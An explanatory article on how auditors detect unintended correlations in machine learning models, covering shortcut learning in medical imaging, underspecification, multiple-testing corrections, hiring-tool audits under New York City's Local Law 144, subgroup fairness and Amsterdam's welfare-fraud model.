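# Methods for discovering unintended correlations learned by machine learning systems

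## What an unintended correlation is and how good test scores hide it

A machine learning model is trained on examples that pair inputs with the right answers, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses. An algorithm adjusts the model until its answers come close to the right ones, but doesn't limit which features of the input the model may use. If one hospital stamps its X-rays with a tag and also treats most of the seriously ill patients, the tag predicts disease, and the model can learn to rely on it. An unintended correlation is a link that a model has learned between the output and an input feature its makers did not want it to use. Researchers also use the terms "spurious correlation" and "shortcut learning". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares such models to a horse that seemed to do sums but was following its trainer's posture.

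A recent case comes from photoacoustic imaging, a young technique that maps blood and oxygen under the skin by sending pulses of laser light into tissue and recording the ultrasound it gives off in response. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, from images of the calf. The images came from 295 people, 153 of them patients, and were taken with two scanners of the same make and model, but the scanners left different traces. One had four broken sensors and produced ring-shaped noise, and in the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. A five-step correction removed most of the visible differences. A model trained to identify the scanner still made no errors, and it was almost as accurate when given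 only a patch of tissue three millimetres square.

The disease was much harder to recognise than the scanner. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of the two groups, the models scored about 0.77 for the disease and 1.0 for the scanner. The team then asked what happens when the scanner predicts the disease. They drew training sets of 96 people, 48 from each scanner and 48 with the disease, and chose how many of the patients came from each scanner. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which in sets balanced this way is the difference between the proportions of people with the disease in the two scanner groups. If 36 of the 48 people from one scanner have the disease and 12 of the 48 from the other do, phi is 36/48 − 12/48 = 0.5.

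Models trained on data with a link of that strength scored well on test sets with the same link, but their scores fell as the link in the test set weakened and then reversed. On a balanced test set of 64 people, Bender and colleagues found that the share of healthy people the model correctly cleared differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners. The share of patients it caught differed by 31 points in the opposite direction, though with so few people, the margin of error around that second figure just extends to zero. The bias was already visible at a phi of 0.25, which means 30 patients from one scanner and 18 from the other. At a phi of 1, the diagnosis depended only on the scanner. The researchers created these links by resampling, so the experiment doesn't show how often real collections contain them. They point out, however, that clinics differ in how many sick people they see,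 and that chance alone can produce an imbalance in small datasets.

### Terms, and two reasons to object

Training data are the examples a model learns from. A held-out test scores the model on examples that its makers set aside beforehand, usually at random from the same collection. A cue is the input feature in an unintended correlation, such as the scanner's noise. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue changes the model's output.

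A model does not necessarily rely on a cue just because the cue correlates with the label in the data or is represented inside the model. When Bender and colleagues balanced the training set so that the scanner no longer predicted the diagnosis, the early stages of the model's computation still contained information about the scanner, but the diagnoses showed no reliable difference between scanners. To measure reliance, an auditor (anyone who examines the model for such problems) can use a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs meant to differ in only one cue, such as scans of the same calf with and without the ring-shaped noise. If the diagnosis changes within the pair, the model relies on the noise, provided that the scans don't differ in some other way. They might, because an edit that removes the noise may also blur the tissue.

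One reason to object to a correlation that helps a model get the answer right is that it may stop helping. The link between scanner and disease holds in one collection of images but disappears when a clinic buys a new machine. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes the same weakness in models that read tumour samples. A model asked to predict mutations in the cancer-associated gene BRAF may rely on microsatellite instability, another tumour feature that often occurs alongside those mutations. When researchers scored such models within narrower groups, such as tumours with that instability, accuracy fell substantially.

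The other reason applies even if the correlation always holds. Suppose a lender's model learns that applicants who write in a certain tone repay less often, and this is true in every branch and every year. If tone correlates with schooling or first language, the lender may still not want to refuse loans because of it, since that would violate equal treatment. Tests at new branches will not reveal the problem, because the model stays accurate there. Somebody has to look for the cue and then decide whether its use is acceptable.

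Both objections can apply to the same system. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, studied the same artery disease and traced a bias between men and women to shortcut learning. Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if it arises from coincidence or from a third variable. That definition covers neither objection well, because a correlation due to a third variable can be stable and useful, and a causal one can be unjust. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, found that researchers use the word more broadly, considering whether a correlation is relevant to the task, generalises, resembles what a human would use, and does harm.

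### A hospital tag in a thousand X-rays

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show disease. A hospital tag appears on 95% of the images that show disease and 5% of those that don't.

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

A model that ignores the lungs and labels an image diseased exactly when it has a tag gets 475 + 475 = 950 images right, or 95%. When the developer tests it on new images from the same source, it scores 95% again, because the tag goes with disease in the same proportions there. At a hospital that uses no tags, and where half the patients are again ill, the model labels everyone healthy. It misses every sick patient, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

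A counterfactual pair shows that this model relies on the tag, because erasing only the tag from a tagged image flips the model's label every time. Breaking down the original score by disease and tag also shows this. All 50 errors come from two groups, the 25 diseased images without a tag and the 25 healthy images with one. The average error is 5%, but in these two groups it is 100%. However, both checks require someone to have thought of the tag.

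Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this outcome. Jiang and colleagues describe the standard objective as the average error over the training examples, which doesn't depend on which feature produced a correct answer. A model can lower that average quickly by relying on a tag that gives the right answer in 95% of cases. They also review evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and may then neglect complicated ones that are more informative. In a similar real case, models for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens that appeared in chest X-rays and differed between hospitals.

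A model can score well on held-out images even when they could hardly contain the answer. Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer* reports on researchers who used more than 25,000 knee X-rays to have models "predict", with surprising accuracy, whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The models must have used something else in the images that happened to correlate with diet, and held-out images from the same source would contain it too.

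### Fifty models with the same score

A second model in the invented example could examine the lungs and also be right 95% of the time. It would tie on the held-out test with the model that reads the tag, so a developer who has only that test could not choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may still behave differently on data from other sources.

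The paper's central experiment is now old but remains the clearest demonstration. The researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of the training examples. On the standard test the fifty models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point, so by the usual measure they were almost identical. The researchers then ran stress tests, which change some condition that should not affect the answer. On pixelated photographs, the spread between the models was up to 24 times as large. Nobody had chosen these differences in how well the models handled pixelation, which came from the random seed.

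*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes more serious problems from the same project than coarsely pixelated photographs. The performance of models that detect eye disease varied more on pictures from a new type of camera than their ordinary scores suggested. Models for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but varied in how well they worked for patients with different skin types. In language models of that period, the random seed affected how much a model relied on the association between gender and occupation. Two developers could therefore follow the same recipe and publish the same score, but end up with models that rely on this unintended correlation to different degrees.

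Later work has confirmed the pattern at the level of single patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical imaging models, fifty for each combination of dataset and design, and varied only the random starting values of the last layer. Within a combination, all but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet they disagreed on the diagnosis in 1.2% of cases for one set of blood cell images and in half of cases for one set of breast ultrasounds. A case counts as a disagreement if even one of the fifty models differs from the rest, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between random seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to support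 the common claim that a new model beats an old one.

Training several copies and comparing them is therefore a useful check, but it reveals only cues that some copies use and others do not. If all fifty had learned the hospital tag, they would have agreed with one another perfectly, and the comparison would not have revealed it. Lockfisch and colleagues did find images that every model got wrong in the same way.

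### False alarms in a long search

Because the held-out score doesn't reveal unintended correlations, an auditor has to test cues one by one, and there may be many, such as tags, scanners, image borders, names and turns of phrase. The conventional significance test accepts a 5% risk of reporting an effect where there is none, so an auditor who tests 100 harmless cues should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

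Real audits mix harmless cues with harmful ones, which makes false alarms harder to spot. Suppose the model relies on 10 of the 100 cues and each test has an 80% chance of detecting real reliance. On average, the auditor finds 8 of the 10. The other 90 produce an average of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false alarms, so more than a third of the cues on the auditor's list are false alarms, and the auditor can't tell from the list which ones.

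The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each cue must pass at 0.05%, which keeps the risk of one or more false alarms across all the tests below 5%. To keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, the auditor then needs roughly 2.4 times as many cases. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported cues. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and allows a more lenient threshold further down the ranking. Auditors can also split their data and search freely in one half. The cues they find there are only candidates, meaning that some method has proposed them but nobody has yet tested whether the model relies on them. If the search produces eight candidates, the auditor tests them on the untouched half and corrects for eight tests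 instead of 100.

In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of spots it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake on a language model called BERT whose internal values were random, so that it had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many components of its internal activity for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion. Some of them passed at the 5% level. A correction for multiple testing removes these false positives, but the paper warns that other patterns survive the correction because they are well above chance, even though they are just as strong in an untrained network. Detecting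 those requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

### What the auditor can get at

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what they have access to. With the training data alone, the auditor of the invented X-ray model could count tags and see that 475 of the 500 diseased images have one. That is good reason to suspect that the model uses the tag, but it does not show that it does. Outside auditors may not get the data itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists summaries of the training data among the kinds of access for outside auditors of the leading AI companies, and a summary is unlikely to mention a tag that nobody noticed.

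An auditor who can only submit inputs and record the model's outputs has what is usually called black-box access (*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 2026). With this access, the auditor can test counterfactual pairs and so measure how much the model relies on any cue the auditor can identify and edit. A regulator investigating after an incident typically has only black-box access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A company that runs someone else's model has intermediate access, with logs and the written instructions to the model but not the weights or training data.

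The weights are the numbers adjusted during training. An auditor who has them can run the model and watch its internal activity, and may find a component that responds to tags even if the auditor hadn't suspected tags beforehand. This component is again only a candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the common technique of reading information out of a model's internals detects what the model encodes, which may differ from what it uses. The weights also let the auditor suppress the component and see whether the diagnoses change.

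Companies resist giving auditors deep access to their models, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor loses without it. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the model's internals it could see. For estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access. Access to the internals was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. So a developer who won't give access to a model's internals could offer more queries instead, at least for the first kind of task. But the classifiers in that task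 were small and took only five input features, and the auditor knew which feature divided the two groups, an advantage that an auditor looking for a cue nobody has identified would not have.

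## Testing a fixed list of correlations and what the list misses

Many audits begin with correlations that somebody already suspects. The auditor chooses a cue or group, and a test for it, before looking at the results. In hiring, auditors usually take the list of groups from discrimination law and compare how often a tool selects people from each group.

### Selection rates and swapped names

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence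 of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio of 0.79 does not in itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a result as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

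z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. The result has to reach 1.96 to meet the conventional 5% threshold. If 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.76 but z is only 1.7, so chance remains a plausible explanation. With 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, the ratio is the same but z is 5.4.

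Neither number shows which cue produced the gap. Women might advance less often because the tool relies on a hobby such as softball, or because fewer of the women who applied have a qualification the job needs. To measure reliance on a cue, auditors use counterfactual pairs. They submit the same application twice and change only the name, so that it suggests a different race or sex. Economists developed this method to study employers. In the largest such study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of the positions. With a language model, an auditor can run thousands of pairs cheaply, although the format and order of the questions can affect the answers. A name swap tests only the name, so a tool that relies on softball but not on names will pass.

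### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must compare selection rates by calculating impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audits use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, giving at most 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 groups. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and, ten business days before using the tool, notify applicants who live in the city.

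The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, this means the tool's output is the only factor, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions, and companies essentially judge for themselves whether they meet the definition. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance." Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

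The law remains in force, but the city has enforced it weakly. The New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city received two complaints in two years. Misrouted calls may be part of the reason, since only three of the state's twelve test calls reached the right office. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts the audits the law requires, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

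Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In Illinois, amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Federal policy is less certain, because a 2025 executive order called into question the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, on which the four-fifths rule is based.

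### Attributes missing from the list or the records

New York's list omits age, disability and pregnancy, although hiring discrimination on these grounds is a long-standing concern. Auditors could add them voluntarily, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported only the groups the law requires. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a current lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who says he was passed over for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, but of these a New York audit would examine only race.

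An attribute on the list can also be missing from the records. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which the law forbids auditors to infer. The researchers calculated how much these gaps could change the impact ratios. Suppose that 40 of 100 known women advance and that another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 are women, the women's selection rate is 27% (40/150) if none of them advance and 60% (90/150) if they all do. If the rate for men is 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones,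 the share fell to 28%.

Even with better records and a longer list of legally protected attributes, audits would not test for most possible cues. The tone of a loan application and a hospital tag, for example, are not protected attributes. If such a cue correlates closely enough with race or sex, an audit by race and sex might detect its effect but would not identify the cue. If the cue is unrelated to the listed groups, every impact ratio can be 1 even when the model relies heavily on it. Automated searches can find some of the factors that no list contains.

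### A million subgroups

An auditor with a complete list of attributes could still miss a correlation by checking each attribute separately. Suppose a tool receives 400 applications, 100 each from black men, black women, white men and white women. It accepts all the black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It therefore accepts half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so separate checks of race and sex would find no difference in acceptance rates.

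| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a model selects every black man and every white woman but no black women or white men, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women then have the same selection rate, as do black and white applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for both sex and race, a perfect score. For black women it is 0/1 = 0. The example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise without anyone intending it. In the paper's experiments on real datasets, standard training methods produced similar violations.

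New York's auditors would catch this case because they have to combine race with sex, but they would miss a similar pattern that also involved age. Suppose half the people in each combination of race and sex are over 40. The tool accepts all black men and white women who are 40 or younger, accepts all white men and black women who are over 40, and rejects everyone else. The selection rate is then 50% for every combination of race and sex, age and race, or age and sex. Only an auditor who combines all three attributes will see that the rate is 100% in some groups and zero in others.

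The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. With ten attributes of three values each, an auditor can define a subgroup by fixing each attribute at one of its values or leaving it open. Those four options per attribute give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, or 1,048,575 without the one that includes everybody. If the auditor tested all of them at the 5% threshold and the tool treated everyone alike, the auditor would get about 52,000 false alarms. With the Bonferroni correction, each test would have to meet a threshold of about one in 21 million.

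Subgroups also become too small to measure reliably. There are 3^10 = 59,049 subgroups that fix all ten attributes, so even a million applicants would average only 17 per subgroup. At that size, a selection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes this as a limit on what an audit can resolve, because as groups get smaller, the uncertainty about each disparity exceeds the disparity itself. It proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling variation can't explain, but its experiments involved a few hundred subgroups at most.

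To handle small groups, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a chosen limit. In the example of the 400 applicants, black women make up a quarter of the population and their rate differs from the overall rate by 0.5, so the product is 0.125. This weighting prevents a small group with a noisy rate from distorting the audit much, but it also means that a real injustice to a small group hardly counts. If a tool that accepts half of all applicants rejects everyone in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, the product is 0.0005.

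Kearns and colleagues also proved how hard it is to find the worst subgroup when there are too many to check individually. An auditor can label each applicant with the tool's decision and train a learning algorithm to predict that label from the protected attributes. If "black and female" turns out to predict rejection, the auditor has found a subgroup that the tool treats differently. The converse also holds, and they showed that auditing a class of subgroups is computationally equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm must find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever the class contains a good one, without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. Even for some very simple classes, such as combinations of attribute values, the problem is hard in the worst case, so no fast method is likely to succeed on every dataset.

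Despite the difficulty of the worst case, algorithms such as logistic regression often learn well on real data, so an auditor can often use them to search for subgroups. Kearns and colleagues applied simple regression to a dataset on crime in US communities, searching among groups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes. They paired this search with a training procedure that corrected the model for the worst group found so far. The resulting models had approximately equal false positive rates across these groups and were still of some use as predictors. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises their follow-up study, in which common methods for making models fair often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial differences between combinations of attributes.

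*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness result to groups made up of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is positive, even when the attributes are normally distributed. An auditor who searches with a heuristic and finds nothing therefore can't be sure that nothing is there. The search also covers only recorded attributes. *CIFA* (2026), a protocol for auditing face analysis, widens the search by crossing demographic attributes with contextual ones, and separates disparities that already appear in one attribute from those that appear only in the combination. But the auditor still has to supply the contextual attributes.

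### Tools that pass on average and fail for particular jobs

The same arithmetic can hide a problem if the auditor combines different decisions. If the table of 400 applicants were divided by two jobs instead of by sex, the tool would accept every black applicant and no white applicant for one job, and do the opposite for the other. The impact ratio for both jobs combined would again be 1.

Bommasani and colleagues found a milder version of this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million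 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics gave the researchers access to its data under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But when the researchers analysed each position separately and corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.32%. These positions were popular, and received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at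 the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Grouping positions into broad occupations did not reveal the problem, because nearly every occupation had an average ratio above 0.8.

The study probably understates the number of affected positions, because only 40% of applicants had stated their race and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 had done so. It does not show that any employer broke the law. An employer can defend a test that predicts job performance, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants or the models were. The games did not openly include race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, so some features of how people played must have differed between racial groups, but comparing outcomes can't identify these cues.

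US guidelines call for this analysis job by job, but New York's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of positions. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they read.

The pymetrics records also show a harm that comparing racial groups would not measure. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In Kline and colleagues' data, by contrast, such rejections occurred at the rate expected from independent decisions. The people whom a vendor's models reject everywhere need not share a race, sex or any other legally protected attribute.

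### Teams of models

An auditor can also test too small a unit, such as one model when several produce the decision together. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied teams of language models that decide how urgently a patient in an emergency department needs care in *Disparity Laundering*. They took 120 real cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the word for the patient's race. Five copies of the same model first answered independently, then debated for two rounds, and a final step combined their views into one decision. The researchers repeated this with five models and four layouts, which determined whose answers each copy could read. In one layout each copy read all the others' answers, and in another it read only its predecessor's.

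In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the team assigned Black patients slightly more urgent care than otherwise identical white patients. Urgency has five levels, and the largest gap for each model was between 0.042 and 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.05 would result if changing the patient's race moved one patient in 20 by one level. The effect is consistent but small compared with the models' ordinary errors, which averaged between 0.71 and 1.04 levels when they answered alone. Each combination ran three times, and 57 of the 60 runs favoured Black patients, while the other three showed no gap. But the 20 combinations are not independent confirmations, because they all used the same 120 cases from one source. The researchers present the gaps as descriptive estimates and did not test each for significance.

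Neither removing every mention of race from the last step's input nor instructing that step to be fair changed the gap by more than about 0.02 levels. Removing race did not help because the earlier answers already differed in their urgency levels and test orders. When the researchers told each member of the team to correct its own bias, the gap grew in 17 of 20 combinations. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the gap, since the models made errors of almost the same size for both versions. Reading the explanations would not have helped much either, because in a rerun where two of the models gave reasons, none of the 1,983 reasons behind decisions that differed between versions mentioned race.

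Counterfactual pairs reveal the gap if the auditor runs both versions through the entire team and compares the final decisions. Testing the models separately would have given a warning here, since each already leaned the same way. But it would not have predicted the size of the effect, because the team's gap was larger than its members' in 12 combinations and smaller in seven. The models seemed unbiased on sex when Wang and colleagues tested them alone, but in one layout a tendency to order more scans for men appeared during the debate and was gone by the final decision. This is a weaker case for auditing the whole team because the final decisions treated the sexes alike, although other members had read the skewed answers by then.

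### Why auditors keep fixed lists

A short list of groups has advantages over an open-ended search. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset because the law requires the same basic figures from every employer. A regulator can check whether an employer has published those figures and fine it if not. A general duty to look for unfair correlations would be much harder to enforce, because the regulator and the employer could disagree about whether the auditor had looked hard enough. An auditor who tests 23 groups at the 5% significance threshold should also expect only about one false alarm from a fair tool.

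Fixing the groups beforehand also makes the result harder to manipulate. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the people it misclassified. An auditor who defines groups after seeing the errors can always make this accusation, while one who works for the vendor can select comparisons that make the model look good. Some researchers call the second practice "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

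New York's list prevents only part of this, because the rules fix the groups but leave much of the choice of data to the auditor. If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the rules set no standard. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. They also found that 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if each group is compared with the one that has the highest selection rate. Auditors had interpreted the rules differently on which groups could be used for comparison.

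Regulators could make the list more useful and keep its advantages. Bommasani and colleagues recommend impact ratios for each position, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a broader set of protected groups. Which groups to include is a political decision as well as a technical one. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of the public comments on New York's draft rules, which found that industry lobbying had helped keep the law focused on race and sex rather than disability, pregnancy and age.

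## Deciding with affected people which correlations would do harm

Whoever draws up an audit's list has to decide which correlations a model should not use, and can't do so from data alone. Most nurses in the world are women, so an image generator that responds to the word "nurse" with pictures of women relies on a correlation that holds both inside and outside its training data. Whether it should rely on that correlation depends on whether people want pictures of the world as it is or of a world in which anyone might be a nurse. Bell and Wang use this example to argue that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer or user expects, and rarely on a property of the data.

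To find out what researchers expect, one review randomly selected 200 of 713 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 frequently cited papers. These 65 papers apply four criteria, and each criterion leaves something for people to decide.

| Criterion | A model should use only correlations that | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | belong to the task | What the task is |
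| Generalizability | hold in new data | Which new data matter |
| Human-likeness | a person would use | Which people, and whether to copy them |
| Harmfulness | do no harm | What counts as harm |

One ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a kind of fish, shows an angler posing with his catch. The angler is irrelevant to the task only because the dataset has no label for anglers. No correlation generalizes to every possible dataset, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify where they need a correlation to hold. Human-likeness is not a firm standard either, because some findings about how people see vary substantially between societies, and developers often want a model that avoids human mistakes.

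The metal tokens in chest X-rays are an easy case because one could object to them on all four grounds. Filters for abusive comments are a harder case. Online abuse often targets minorities, so a comment that mentions gay people is more likely than average to be abusive. This correlation satisfies generalizability because it is real and stable, and a filter that uses it may do well on new data. But it fails on harm because the filter will also remove harmless comments by and about gay people. Bell and Wang cite a study in which such systems often rated neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

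In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs often used to study unintended correlations, 95% of the blond people are women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Researchers object to this because gender is a sensitive attribute, although getting someone's hair colour wrong is unlikely to hurt anyone much.

An engineer who understands the task can reasonably guess which features are relevant. To judge which correlations would do harm, the engineer also needs to know what happens to a person whose comment disappears or whose benefit arrives late, and people who have been through this are likely to know things the engineer doesn't.

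### Mapping conflicts between values

Affected people may raise concerns that a developer can't address all at once. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to notice this early by arranging eleven values in a circle, so that neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance sit opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness, non-discrimination and respect for the public interest sit opposite contestability, human control and human agency, which give individuals power over a decision.

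Yurrita and colleagues illustrate the framework's five steps with an imaginary team that is automating life insurance decisions. First, the team picks the values that matter most, here privacy and explainability. Second, it breaks each value into criteria, such as an applicant's right to have data erased. Third, it chooses something observable for each criterion, which can be a measurement, a working practice or a document. Fourth, it brings in developers, auditors, experts in the field (here doctors and an insurance specialist) and the people the system makes decisions about. Finally, it chooses a way of presenting the system that suits each of these groups.

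In the example, the team finds a conflict between explanation and privacy when it compares its choices. Some methods explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical records. A team that worked on explanations and privacy at different times might not have noticed.

The circle doesn't weight the values, so the team can't use it to decide which should take priority. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the system well doesn't resolve a trade-off. A single value can also conflict with itself, as with fairness, for which the framework lists eight definitions, and a system cannot satisfy some of them together. Amsterdam ran into this problem with a real model.

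### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, using city documents and interviews. The city had reason to be careful, because an algorithm for spotting fraud in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal over which the Dutch government resigned in 2021. Even an ordinary investigation can be hard on applicants, since officials may demand bank records or visit their homes unannounced while the money is delayed. By the city's figures, more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

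Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a mostly separate contribution from each input so that people can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and likely stand-ins such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigators had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

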